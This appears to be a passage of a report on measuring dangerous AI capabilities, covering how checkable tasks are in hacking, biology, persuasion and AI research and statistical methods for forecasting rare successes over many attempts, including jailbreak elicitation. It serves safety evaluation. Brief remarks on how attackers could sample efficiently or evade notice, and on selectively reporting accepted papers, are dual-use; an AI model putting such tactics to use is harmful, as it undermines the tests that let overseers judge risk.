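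Complete attacks also require many steps. In its system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI concluded that its models could find flaws and pieces of exploits but could not carry out whole attacks on hardened targets without human help. This may no longer be true, because OpenAI later found evidence that Astra might reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

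### Biology

In biology, checking a model's plan usually requires laboratory work. A model can write a plausible plan in seconds, but testing it takes equipment, materials, skilled people and often days of waiting.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with such work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them five tasks representing skills used in advanced virus research. Half could use the internet but not AI, and the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with some safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

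Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These were too few successes to measure the effect of AI precisely. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps.

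Unlimited attempts mattered much less in this trial than they do in software. If one attempt takes a week and succeeds 5% of the time, eight weeks of consecutive attempts give a 34% chance of at least one success. Some attempts can run in parallel, but each still needs a person's work and attention. The trial did not separate the effect of this limit from that of the participants' lack of skill.

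On one of the harder tasks in the study, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not tell the wrong suggestions from the right ones. Participants with AI placed their first orders sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right things. Asking the model again would have given them more suggestions but no way to check which to trust. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, so we should not assume the result holds for the models of late 2026.

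#### Protein design

Checks are becoming much cheaper in some parts of biology. Protein designers often look for binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target molecule, which is a common first step in developing a drug. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reported laboratory evidence of binding across five targets. The success rate appears in the title of a UA.News article, *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). At that rate, a laboratory has to test about nine designs for each one that binds.

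*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reported a higher rate for a different set of targets. Claude models ran existing design software without human help on the scientific decisions, and two commercial laboratories tested the designs. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound their targets. The targets and tools differed, so the two success rates do not show which company's model is better.

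Early projects in this field had to test 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find binders, and recent ones need tens to hundreds. Part of the improvement comes from software that predicts which designs will bind, so that only the most promising go to the laboratory. The predictions are informative but far from perfect. Of the designs that Claude ranked first, 49% bound. If a laboratory test cost $200, testing 10,000 designs would cost $2 million and testing 30 would cost $6,000. Shanehsazzadeh also allowed up to $10,000 of computing for each set of 30 designs against a single target. At Mythos Preview's 35% success rate in those runs, that comes to up to about $950 per binder before laboratory costs.

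These results show that a cheap computer check can replace thousands of laboratory tests, but binding is one of the easiest properties to measure. A protein that binds may still do nothing useful in a living body, and testing whether it does costs far more. A commercial laboratory's staff would also see the designs, which someone planning harm would want to avoid.

Robots may also lower the cost of laboratory work. The Decoder described a system in which GPT-5 planned experiments and an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks carried them out, hundreds of tiny reactions at a time. The system cut the cost of producing a standard test protein from $698 to $422 per gram. Those figures measure the cost of making the protein rather than the cost of a check, so they don't show how much cheaper each experiment became. But the system demonstrates that a model can learn from laboratory results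 without a person handling every sample.

### Persuasion and fraud

Persuasion is hard to check for a different reason. Someone who agrees with a political message after reading it may have agreed before, so a single attempt provides very little evidence that the message worked. To find out whether it changed anyone's mind, a researcher has to compare people who saw it with similar people who did not.

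Small effects take larger and more expensive trials to detect than large ones. Suppose half the population supports a policy and a message raises that to 52%. A trial needs about 9,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. At one dollar per person, that trial costs about $20,000. Detecting an increase to 60% would take fewer than 400 people per group and cost less than $800.

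Noise also makes it hard to pick the best of many attempts. If 100 equally effective messages are each tested on 400 people, and about half of the people agree, the top message will typically score about six percentage points above the average by luck alone. An attacker who chose it would expect an improvement that does not exist. Larger tests or a second round would expose the mistake, at extra cost. Simulated readers would be cheaper, but their reactions may differ from real people's. Hong and colleagues note that trials with human participants, including trials of political persuasion, have often produced results that differed from what computer benchmarks had led researchers to expect.

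Fraud is much easier to check than a change of opinion, because the fraudster wants the victim to send money, and a payment shows that the attempt worked. Fraudsters can also try someone else after each failure. The main obstacles are the same as on live networks, since recipients can report a suspicious message and an email provider can then block the rest.

### AI research

Automated AI research concerns safety researchers because models that improve their successors could speed up the arrival of other dangerous abilities. A program can score some of this work. If the goal is to train a small model faster, for example, it can measure the training time and the quality of the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists many such tests, including one in which agents beat the human record for training a small language model quickly. But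 finding out whether a new method helps a very large model may take an expensive training run, because results from small models don't always carry over.

Other research has no such score. Someone has to choose a worthwhile question, decide what evidence would answer it and notice when an approach has failed. To test an agent on this kind of research, Kirgis and colleagues gave one running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, plus computing for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as if they were conference submissions.

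The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed promising ideas but dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both stopped with more than half their budget unspent, so a larger budget would not have helped by itself. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

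The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Such evidence is scarce because each check takes an expert on that exact question several days. Repeated sampling would take a great deal of expert time if someone had to read every attempt that closely.

Ordinary peer review takes fewer resources but is unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which a leading AI conference gave the same papers to two committees. The experiments found that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions produce at least one acceptance 88% of the time, and a developer could announce it without mentioning the rejections.

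### Will more tasks become checkable?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that most tests of automated AI research measure only verifiable tasks. In an earlier essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) predicted rapid progress wherever a clear signal exists, such as in making AI systems run more efficiently. They doubted that this would lead to explosive progress overall, because the parts that don't speed up would hold back the rest. If half of research work became a hundred times faster and the other half stayed the same, research as a whole would go only about twice as fast.

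There is reasonable evidence for a gap but little evidence that it is growing. Kapoor and Narayanan were also on the team behind the two-paper study, so the essays and the study are not independent. A single round of tests also cannot show a trend. The team plans to repeat the tests with newer models, which would show whether open-ended research is catching up.

The boundary between the two kinds of task will probably also move. The Android probes let a program detect flaws that had required human judgement. Protein-prediction software replaced most of a slow laboratory search with a fast one on a computer. In both cases, experts built a check once, and models could then use it thousands of times. As models get better at writing code, they may build more of these checks themselves.

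An inaccurate simulator produces false positives, which are a serious problem when real successes are rare. Simulators therefore help most when a reliable final test exists and only a few candidates need it, as with the 30 protein designs per target. They help least when the final test is slow, dangerous or likely to alert someone.

AI reviewers might do the same job for research. The agents in the two-paper study asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and those reviews raised many of the problems the human authors later identified. Over dozens of rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents failed more at using the criticism than at getting it, since they mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. It is unknown whether such a reviewer could pick out one good paper among a thousand, because neither project gave it a good paper to recognise.

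## Predicting success over many attempts from a few

Evaluators often make between three and a hundred attempts at each task, but an attacker may make thousands. Anthropic ran three trials of each variant in its *exploit evals*, which test whether models can exploit software flaws. Evaluators can't directly measure pass@k when k is larger than the number of attempts they made, so they usually have to predict pass@1,000.

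### What zero successes show

The results that seem most reassuring in a safety test are complete failures. If a model fails n independent attempts at a task, the usual 95% upper limit on its success rate is the value of p at which n failures in a row would happen 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Failures in a row | p may still be as high as |
|---|---|
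| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Above about 30 attempts, the limit is close to 3/n. The limit is the worst case compatible with the data, and the true rate may well be far lower. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses the same formula to decide when to stop testing. For example, 299 failures in a row support the claim that p is below 1%, but no number of failures proves that p is zero.

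After 100 failures and no successes, the success rate per attempt, p, could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), and at that rate a thousand attempts would almost certainly include a success. In general, n failures with no successes put an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(k/n) on pass@k. To show that pass@1,000 is below 50%, an evaluator needs about 4,300 attempts, all failures. Showing that it is below 5% takes about 58,000. Showing that a persistent attacker is unlikely to succeed therefore takes many more attempts than the attacker would make.

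Spreading the attempts over many tasks helps estimate the average success rate but not the rate on each task. Suppose a model fails ten attempts at each of 50 tasks. The 500 failures imply an average success rate of at most about 0.6%, but any one task could still have a success rate of 26%, and an attacker might choose that task.

#### Tasks with several stages

Agents rarely complete long dangerous tasks, so evaluators sometimes divide a task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state for each one. Phuong and colleagues did this in a 2024 test of Google's Gemini 1.0 models. On one task with four milestones, two models each failed all ten tries at every milestone.

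Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculated how many tries such an agent could make before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. They counted each try at a single milestone separately. They got 185 tries if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if it keeps the milestones it has already passed.

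The forty failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8% at each of the four milestones. At that rate, an agent that loses its progress after a failure, and so needs four successes in a row, would finish about once in 16,600 runs. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, and at the same rate its chance of getting them passes 1% at the eleventh try. An intruder who keeps a foothold in a network after a failed step is closer to the second case.

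The calculation also assumes that the agent does not improve from try to try, find a route around a milestone, or reach a state easier than the prepared one. The test cannot check these assumptions. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work in which milestone-based estimates were lower than the success rate on the complete task.

### Extending a straight line

When a model solves some of the tasks, its successes provide more to work with. The simplest forecast plots pass@k against k on logarithmic axes, fits a straight line to the measured values and extends it. Kazdan and colleagues tested a version that fits

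$$\log(\text{pass@}k)=a\log k+c .$$

This line often predicted success rates above 100%. Suppose pass@1 is 20% and pass@10 is 40%. The predicted rate doubles with every tenfold increase in attempts, so it reaches 80% at 100 attempts and 160% at 1,000. The exponentiated power law that Brown and colleagues fitted cannot exceed 100%. From the same two points, it predicts 59% at 100 attempts and 74% at 1,000. The impossible rates therefore come from the version tested, but the other problems that Kazdan and colleagues identify affect both versions.

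The points on an estimated pass@k curve are not independent, because they all come from the same attempts. If a task has three successes in 30 attempts, those two numbers determine every estimate from pass@1 to pass@30, so the 30 points add no information beyond them.

The points also differ greatly in reliability, but ordinary regression gives them equal weight. For a task with p = 0.02 and 30 attempts, the standard deviation is 2.6 percentage points for the estimate of pass@1 and 50 percentage points for the estimate of pass@30.

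Even with perfect data, extrapolating from the early part of the curve can give the wrong answer, because a power law usually appears only at large k. Suppose the average failure rate after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.05/k^0.2. The first term dominates at small k and the second at large k. A straight line on logarithmic axes through the failure rates at one and ten attempts predicts a failure rate of 0.2% at 1,000 attempts, but the true rate is 1.3%.

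### Modelling how difficulty varies

The alternative is to estimate f(p), the distribution of success rates across tasks, and calculate pass@k from it. This is hard mainly because a task with no successes in b attempts has an observed rate of zero, but its true rate could be anything from zero to a few times 1/b.

To deal with this, Schaeffer and colleagues sorted tasks into bins by observed success rate. They then took a Beta distribution or a similar curve stretched to fit the highest observed rate, and fitted it to the number of tasks in each bin. On artificial data with a known power law, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the straight line's error or, equivalently, needed 100 to 10,000 times less compute for the same accuracy.

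Kazdan and Schaeffer worked on both papers, and the later one criticises this method. When Kazdan and colleagues used it to forecast pass@k at large k, the forecasts were consistently too low because the binning put too much weight on success rates near zero.

#### The beta-binomial method

Kazdan and colleagues removed the bins. They assume that each task's success rate comes from a Beta(α, β) distribution, an idea that Levi had explored in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024), and that the attempts at each task are independent. The probability of seeing s successes in b attempts is then

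$$\Pr(s\mid b,\alpha,\beta)=\binom{b}{s}\frac{B(s+\alpha,\;b-s+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where B is the beta function. The formula averages over every possible value of p, so a task with no successes counts as evidence of difficulty without being assigned a rate of exactly zero. With Beta(0.5, 1), for example, there is a 27% chance that a task shows no successes in ten attempts. If far more than 27% of the tasks in a test show none, other values of α and β will fit better.

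The evaluator multiplies these probabilities across all tasks and finds the α and β that make the product largest. The evaluator then forecasts pass@k as one minus Bay and Yearick's formula for average failure, B(α, β + k)/B(α, β).

The method also works when tasks have different numbers of attempts, which allows the evaluator to concentrate on the hard ones. The full procedure is:

1. Find the tasks with the fewest successes so far.
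2. Among those, pick the task with the fewest attempts, breaking ties at random.
3. Make one attempt at it and record the result.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, then fit α and β and calculate pass@k.

In practice, the evaluator gives every task one attempt, then keeps retrying only the unsolved tasks until the model has solved them all. This gives more attempts to tasks with very low success rates, which mostly determine pass@k at large k. For a simpler estimator, Kazdan and colleagues derive the ideal number of attempts per task, assuming that the evaluator already knows each task's success rate, p. This number is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2k−1), which is greatest at p = 1/(2k). When k is 1,000, a task with p = 0.05% should get about 3,000 times as many attempts as one with p = 1%.

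In simulations, the extra sampling helped most when there were a few hard tasks among many easy ones. It made little difference when most tasks were hard, because few tasks dropped out and freed up attempts. Dangerous-capability tests often consist mostly of hard tasks, since models fail most of them.

#### The same rule as a way to solve more tasks

Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, proposed the same order of attempts, but to solve as many tasks as possible on a fixed budget. They prove that no other way of dividing independent attempts does better on average when nobody knows in advance which tasks are hard. In Brown and colleagues' software-repair data, this order solved the same share of bugs with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts than working on each bug until it was fixed. An attacker with many interchangeable targets could also use it.

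The results of each round also give an estimate of the power-law exponent. If success rates follow a Beta distribution, the exponent equals α, and the ratio of tasks unsolved at the start of a round to tasks solved during it rises by 1/α each round. For Beta(0.5, 1), this ratio is 3 in the first round, 5 in the second and 7 in the third. Meir and colleagues used 15 rounds of Llama 3.1 8B's attempts at HumanEval to estimate an exponent of 0.34, the same value they got from up to 100 attempts at every task.

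### Forecasts compared with real attempts

Kazdan and colleagues tested their method on data in which models had already made 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems. The problems came from MATH, CodeContests and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests used to test jailbreaks. The researchers gave each forecasting method only a small sample of the attempts and compared its forecasts with pass@k calculated from all 10,000 attempts per problem. In the main comparison, the sample was 10,000 attempts in total, or between 50 and 100 per problem.

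The beta-binomial method with extra sampling gave the most accurate predictions across the models and datasets. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of that of the other methods, so its typical error was less than a third of theirs.

The new method changed both the fitting and the sampling, while the older methods used the same number of attempts on every problem. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not easily separate the two effects in the real data, but they could in a simulation with 64 tasks, success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an average of four attempts per task. When forecasting pass@1,000 with equal sampling, the typical error was 0.4 percentage points for the beta-binomial fit and 17 for the binned fit. Extra sampling of hard tasks cut these errors to about 0.2 and 5 points. But evenly spread success rates follow a Beta distribution,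 which the beta-binomial method assumes, so the simulation gave that method ideal conditions.

Ten thousand attempts per problem are also too few to distinguish between success rates much below one in 10,000. Kazdan and colleagues point out that leading AI developers need forecasts for far more attempts. These developers can also collect larger samples, which might make power-law fits more useful to them.

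#### Five attempts on newer benchmarks

Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) extended the approach in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* by allowing a mixture of up to four Beta distributions. They had 80 attempts per task for 104 combinations of model and benchmark, fitted the mixture to five or ten attempts per task, and used all 80 as the reference. On one of their measures, the average of pass@1 to pass@60, the mixture fitted to ten attempts per task had an average error of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for putting each task's observed success rate into the formula for pass@k.

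On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, five attempts per problem gave 95% confidence intervals 25 to 30 points wide. The intervals contained the reference value for all 20 models, but a range that wide may not show which side of a threshold a model is on. Much of the width comes from having only 30 tasks, and many dangerous-capability tests are no larger. The forecasts also extrapolated only twelvefold, from 5 attempts to 60, whereas going from 5 to 1,000 is a 200-fold extrapolation. Once a model has made k attempts per task, the direct estimate of pass@k is more accurate than the fitted one.

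### What more tasks cannot reveal

A larger set of tasks narrows the intervals, but only if the assumed distribution is right. Singh and Singh proved that n attempts per task generally do not determine average pass@k for k greater than n, even with unlimited tasks.

A test with n attempts per task gives the share of tasks with no successes, the share with one success, and so on up to n. These shares contain exactly the same information as the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ, which statisticians call the first n moments of the distribution. The average failure rate after k attempts depends on the first k moments. For three attempts,

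$$\text{average failure}(3)=1-3\,\overline{p}+3\,\overline{p^2}-\overline{p^3},$$

where the bars denote averages over tasks. An evaluator who makes two attempts per task can estimate the first two averages but not the third, so the failure rate after three attempts remains unknown.

The following three sets of tasks have the same first two moments. In each set, a model that makes two attempts per task will solve a third of the tasks twice, a third once and a third not at all.

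| Success rates in the set | Average failure after 2 attempts | After 10 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of tasks at 0, the rest at 2/3 | 33.3% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 33.3% | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| Three-quarters at 1/3, the rest at 1 | 33.3% | 1.3% | effectively 0 |

Any other distribution that gives the same results with two attempts has a failure rate between those in the top and bottom rows at every larger k.

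Testing with more attempts per task delays the point at which two sets of tasks with matching results diverge, but doesn't prevent it. Singh and Singh constructed a set with 33 carefully chosen success rates, the lowest about 0.13%, that gives the same results over 64 attempts per task as a set with evenly spread success rates. After 1,000 attempts, the two sets' average failure rates still differ by less than a tenth. After 10,000, one task in 10,000 remains unsolved in the evenly spread set, compared with fewer than one in 100 million in the other. Beyond that, the failure rate falls as a power law in the evenly spread set and exponentially in the other.

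#### How much it matters on real tasks

Singh and Singh then used the success rates in Brown and colleagues' data to calculate how uncertain an evaluator would still be with unlimited tasks of the same kind but only 16 or 64 attempts at each. The table gives the average failure rate after 1,000 attempts.

| Tasks and Llama 3 model | Failure rate from the full data | Possible range with 16 attempts | Possible range with 64 attempts |
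|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 6.7% | 0.09–16.8% | 6.6–6.8% |
| MATH, 70B | 3.1% | 0.003–7.6% | 3.1–3.2% |
| GSM8K, 70B | 0.21% | 0.21–0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, 70B | 71.3% | 50.3–77.5% | 71.3% |

With data from 16 attempts, the highest possible failure rate at 1,000 attempts is between 1.5 and 2,600 times the lowest. The uncertainty can matter more for safety when this ratio is small. The ratio is 2,600 for the 70B model on MATH, but pass@1,000 is between 92% and nearly 100%, so the model solves almost everything either way. On CodeContests, where the ratio is only 1.5, pass@1,000 could be from 22% to 50%. If those were hacking tasks, the difference could decide which safeguards a developer applies.

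The narrow ranges with 64 attempts depend on having unlimited tasks. Singh and Singh needed 120-digit arithmetic for the calculation, and ordinary 16-digit arithmetic failed on all four sets. A test with about a hundred tasks measures the share of tasks with no successes only to within several percentage points, so its ranges would be much wider.

#### The GSM8K forecast

The beta-binomial method can give a wrong forecast even when the data are sufficient for an accurate one. Singh and Singh fitted it to the results expected from 64 attempts per task, again with unlimited tasks. On GSM8K, it forecast that 0.001% of tasks would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The estimate supported by the data was about 0.21%, with a plausible range of 0.09% to 0.38%, so the forecast understated the remaining failures at least 85-fold.

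A single task caused the error. The model solved it in 13 of 10,000 attempts, while its success rate on each of the other 126 was above 20%. A Beta curve that fits the 126 easy tasks assigns almost no probability to a success rate that low. On the other three sets, the method instead overstated the remaining failures by 6% to 43%.

All four forecasts of pass@1,000 were within about four percentage points of the estimates from the full data. That may be accurate enough to judge how many tasks a persistent attacker could solve, but it is not enough to decide whether a particular task will remain unsolved.

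#### A bound that needs no assumed distribution

Singh and Singh also give a simple bound that makes no assumption about how difficulty varies. Let a and b be the lower and upper ends of a 95% confidence interval for the share of tasks that n attempts leave unsolved. Then, for any k above n, the average failure rate is between

$$a^{k/n}\quad\text{and}\quad b .$$

The upper end holds because a solved task stays solved after further attempts. The lower end is what the average failure rate would be if all the tasks were equally hard, since differences in difficulty can only slow its decline.

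The bound is useful for numbers of attempts just above n. If 16 attempts leave exactly a third of tasks unsolved, 32 attempts leave between a ninth and a third unsolved. But the bound soon becomes very wide. In simulated tests with 16 attempts at each of 128 MATH problems, the bound on Llama 3 8B's failure rate after 1,000 attempts typically ran from almost 0% to 42%.

The result is similar when a model fails every attempt. Suppose it fails all 16 attempts at each of 100 tasks drawn at random from a larger pool. The 95% interval for the share of tasks unsolved after 16 attempts then starts at 96.4%. Raising this to the power 1,000/16 gives a lower bound of 10% for the share unsolved after 1,000 attempts, so average pass@1,000 could still be as high as 90% even after 1,600 failures.

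### More tasks or more attempts per task

The best way to divide a fixed number of attempts among tasks depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) shows that attempting as many tasks as possible once each gives the most precise estimate of the average single-attempt success rate. A second attempt at the same task partly repeats the information from the first, while an attempt at a new task also provides information about how tasks differ. For example, if success rates across tasks follow a Beta(0.5, 1) distribution, one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks estimates the average with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 3.2 points for ten attempts at each of 100 tasks.

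Good tasks also cost money to build. If preparing a task costs c_p and each attempt costs c_r, the best number of attempts per task is

$$n^{*}=\sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_r}\cdot\frac{\sigma_W^2}{\sigma_B^2}},$$

where σ²_W is the average variance between attempts at the same task and σ²_B is the variance of success rates between tasks. In the Beta(0.5, 1) example, the ratio of the variances is 1.5. If a new task costs as much as 100 attempts, the evaluator should make about 12 attempts at each. Realistic hacking tasks can take experts days to build, so even a test of average performance may justify more than a handful of attempts.

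Predicting pass@1,000 calls for more attempts per task, because adding tasks does not raise the largest k that an evaluator can measure directly. Even when the evaluator concentrates on the hardest tasks, the forecast depends on the assumed distribution wherever k exceeds the number of attempts.

An evaluator can combine the two by running the model a few times on every task, then many more times on a random sample of the unsolved ones. Because the sample is random, the results also apply to the unsolved tasks left out. Epoch AI did this on a small scale when it ran GPT-5 another 100 times on ten unsolved FrontierMath problems.

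### When to trust a fitted forecast

A fitted curve can still predict well. Singh and Singh ask evaluators to report separately what they measured directly, the full range of results their data allow, and what a particular model of difficulty predicts. They also want each forecast to include how accurately the method predicted data that was not used to fit it. For example, an evaluator with 100 attempts per task can fit the curve to the first ten, predict pass@100 and compare the prediction with the measured value.

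Kazdan and colleagues' tests make the beta-binomial method a reasonable default for similar tasks and numbers of attempts. Accurate forecasts at one number of attempts are weaker evidence that the method will work at larger numbers, because two distributions of per-problem success rates can imply the same results up to 64 attempts and different results beyond that. The method has also been tested mostly on benchmarks where models had some successes within a few attempts.

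Dangerous-capability tests often produce no successes. If every attempt at every task fails, a maximum-likelihood beta-binomial fit pushes all the success rates towards zero and forecasts a pass@k of zero for any k. That forecast contains no information about rare successes. Suppose a model has a 0.1% success rate on one of 100 tasks and cannot do the other 99 at all. Sixty-four attempts at each task would produce no successes 94% of the time, yet an attacker who made 1,000 attempts at the one feasible task would have a 63% chance of succeeding. To detect such a task, the evaluator needs either many more attempts or a measurement of how close each failed attempt came to success.

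## Forecasting extreme cases with extreme value theory

If an evaluator can score how close each attempt came to success, they can use extreme value theory to extrapolate from the scores even when every attempt fails. Engineers use the same theory to estimate the size of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of river measurements. Similarly, the highest risk scores among 1,000 queries can suggest how high the scores will go among 100,000.

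### Three families of tails

Suppose someone draws n independent values from one distribution and keeps the largest, Mₙ. As n grows, the largest value tends to rise, so the central theorem describes a rescaled version, (Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ. If any choice of the constants aₙ and bₙ makes this settle into a stable distribution, that distribution has the form

$$G(x)=\exp\left\{-(1+\xi x)^{-1/\xi}\right\},$$

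apart from a shift and a change of units. The shape parameter ξ (the Greek letter xi) separates three families:

- Fréchet (ξ > 0): the tail is heavy and falls as a power law, so the largest values can dwarf typical ones.
- Gumbel (ξ = 0): the tail is light. The normal and exponential distributions belong here, and G(x) becomes exp(−e^(−x)).
- Weibull (ξ < 0): there is an upper limit that no value can exceed.

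A companion result covers all the values above a high threshold u. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, note that for most well-known distributions these values approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution with the same ξ:

$$P(X>u+y\mid X>u)\approx\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where σ sets the scale. When ξ = 0, the right-hand side is e^(−y/σ). If one value in n₀ exceeds u, solving for the level Q(n) that one value in n exceeds gives

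$$Q(n)\approx u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{n}{n_0}\right)^{\xi}-1\right],$$

or u + σ log(n/n₀) when ξ = 0. The table applies this to three tails that agree at the one-in-100 level, with u = 10 and σ = 1.

| Level exceeded by one value in | ξ = −0.5 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 11.4 | 12.3 | 14.3 |
| 10,000 | 11.8 | 14.6 | 28.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.0 | 19.2 | 208 |

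A long-range forecast therefore depends heavily on the shape parameter ξ, which is hard to estimate from a few values. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives the large-sample standard error of the estimate as (1 + ξ) divided by the square root of the number of values above the threshold. With ten such values and a true ξ of zero, the standard error is 0.32, so the estimate could easily fall anywhere between −0.6 and 0.6. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ between two models takes at least 1,570 values above the threshold for each model.

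The tail's shape parameter, ξ, also depends on the scale of measurement. Zhou ran four open models on 30,000 prompts each and scored each response by its probability of being toxic. The top 5% of scores gave estimates of ξ between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean a very heavy tail with no upper limit, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. Zhou then converted the scores to log-odds, which have no upper limit. On that scale, the top 1% gave estimates between −0.18 and 0, and the generalized Pareto distribution fitted the scores of all four models acceptably. An evaluator therefore has to choose a suitable scale before extrapolating.

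### What the extreme is an extreme of

Three forecasts have similar names, but each depends on a different tail. One uses the elicitation probability, the probability that a single sampled response to a given query shows the behaviour of interest.

| Quantity to forecast | What varies | Tail that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the riskiest of many queries | Elicitation probability, between queries | Upper tail of elicitation probabilities |
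| Score of the best of many attempts at one task | Score, between attempts | Upper tail of that task's scores |
| Number of attempts until the first success | Success rate, between tasks | Left tail of success rates |

#### Waiting for the first success

For a single task, the number of attempts until the first success has a light tail, because the chance of k failures in a row falls exponentially with k.

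For a task picked at random from a varied set, the chance that the first success takes more than k attempts equals the average failure rate after k attempts. By Schaeffer and colleagues' theorem, this chance falls as k^(−b) when the density of per-attempt success rates p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero.

A generalized Pareto tail with positive ξ falls as k^(−1/ξ). The tail of the waiting times falls as k^(−b), so ξ = 1/b and the waiting times belong to the heavy-tailed Fréchet family.

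The average number of attempts needed to solve a task, 1/p, also has a power-law tail, because the share of tasks with a success rate below 1/z shrinks as z^(−b). *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses the same algebra to describe how far a model's answers fall short of the maximum reward.

In the Beta(0.5, 1) set from the earlier examples, b = 0.5 and ξ = 2. Half the tasks take three attempts or fewer, but one in ten takes more than about 80, one in 100 more than about 8,000, and one in 1,000 more than about 800,000. Making the set ten times larger typically makes the longest wait 100 times longer. The mean wait over the whole distribution is infinite, as it is whenever b is 1 or less. An average from a real test is therefore a poor guide to the hardest tasks, and it will tend to rise as the evaluator adds tasks and attempts.

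The evaluator still has to estimate b from the success rates, for example with a beta-binomial fit.

### The Gumbel-tail method

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed their method to forecast the riskiest of many queries. A query that produces a refusal nearly every time may still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 responses. Such small probabilities differ between queries, so an evaluator can study their upper tail without having seen a single harmful response. The method has six steps:

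1. Collect m evaluation queries from the same distribution as the queries expected after release.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, p.
3. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
4. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. The i-th highest of m scores gets the value i/(m + 1), the estimated share of queries that score at least as high.
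5. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score.
6. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score back to a probability.

The two logarithms in step 3 convert the probability p, which must lie between 0 and 1, into a score that can be any number. The negative logarithm of p runs from infinity (impossible) down to 0 (certain), and taking the negative logarithm of that gives a score that rises with p. However far we extrapolate the score, it converts back to a valid probability.

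Step 5 assumes that the scores have a Gumbel-type tail, so that the share of queries above a score falls exponentially. Writing S(ψ) for that share,

$$\log S(\psi)=c-\frac{\psi}{\sigma}$$

for high scores. By definition, one query in n scores above Q(n), so S(Q(n)) = 1/n. Substituting this gives −log n = c − Q(n)/σ, and hence

$$Q(n)=\sigma\,(\log n+c).$$

The corresponding formula in Jones and colleagues' paper has the opposite sign on the intercept c. This appears to be a mistake, because the formula does not follow from the line before it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct sign.

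Undoing the two logarithms gives the forecast elicitation probability:

$$p(n)=\exp\left(-A\,n^{-\sigma}\right),\qquad A=e^{-\sigma c}.$$

This has the same form as the curve that Brown and colleagues fitted to pass@k, but their curve gives the share of tasks solved within k attempts, whereas p(n) is the threshold that one query in n has an elicitation probability above.

Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel assumption mainly by an analogy with training. A model's prediction error tends to fall as a power law in training compute, and they suggest that searching through more queries may act like more training. They acknowledge that the general theorem also allows the other two families. Fixing ξ at zero is practical, though, because ten scores are far too few to estimate ξ.

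#### A worked forecast

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 queries and finds that one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.001. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 9.21 and 6.91, so going from one query in 100 to one in 1,000 multiplies the negative logarithm by 0.75. If ψ follows a straight line, each further tenfold step multiplies the negative logarithm by 0.75 again.

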